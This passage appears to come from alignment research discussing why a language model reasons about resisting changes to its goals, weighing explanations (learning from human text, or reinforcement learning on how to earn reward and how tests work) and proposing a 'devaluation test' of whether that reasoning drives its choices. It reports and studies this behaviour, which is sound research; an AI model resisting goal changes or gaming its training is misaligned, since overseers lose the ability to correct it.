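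Neither instructions nor a prompt about training explains the reasoning. The model may have learned it from human text, since people have written a great deal about AI systems that resist changes to their goals. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it developed during reinforcement learning, from reasoning about how to earn reward and how the tests worked. Giving an earlier version of the model a description of the training could help to separate these explanations. If that version reasoned in the same way, the training itself might have added little.

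A model's written reasoning doesn't prove what controls its actions, because the model may write down a consideration that makes no difference to its choice. A devaluation test would give the model the same task with and without convincing evidence that its answers can't affect any future training. If its choices change, they probably depend on the expected effect on later models. If they stay the same, the experimenter should check that the model believed the evidence and had no other good reason to choose as it did.
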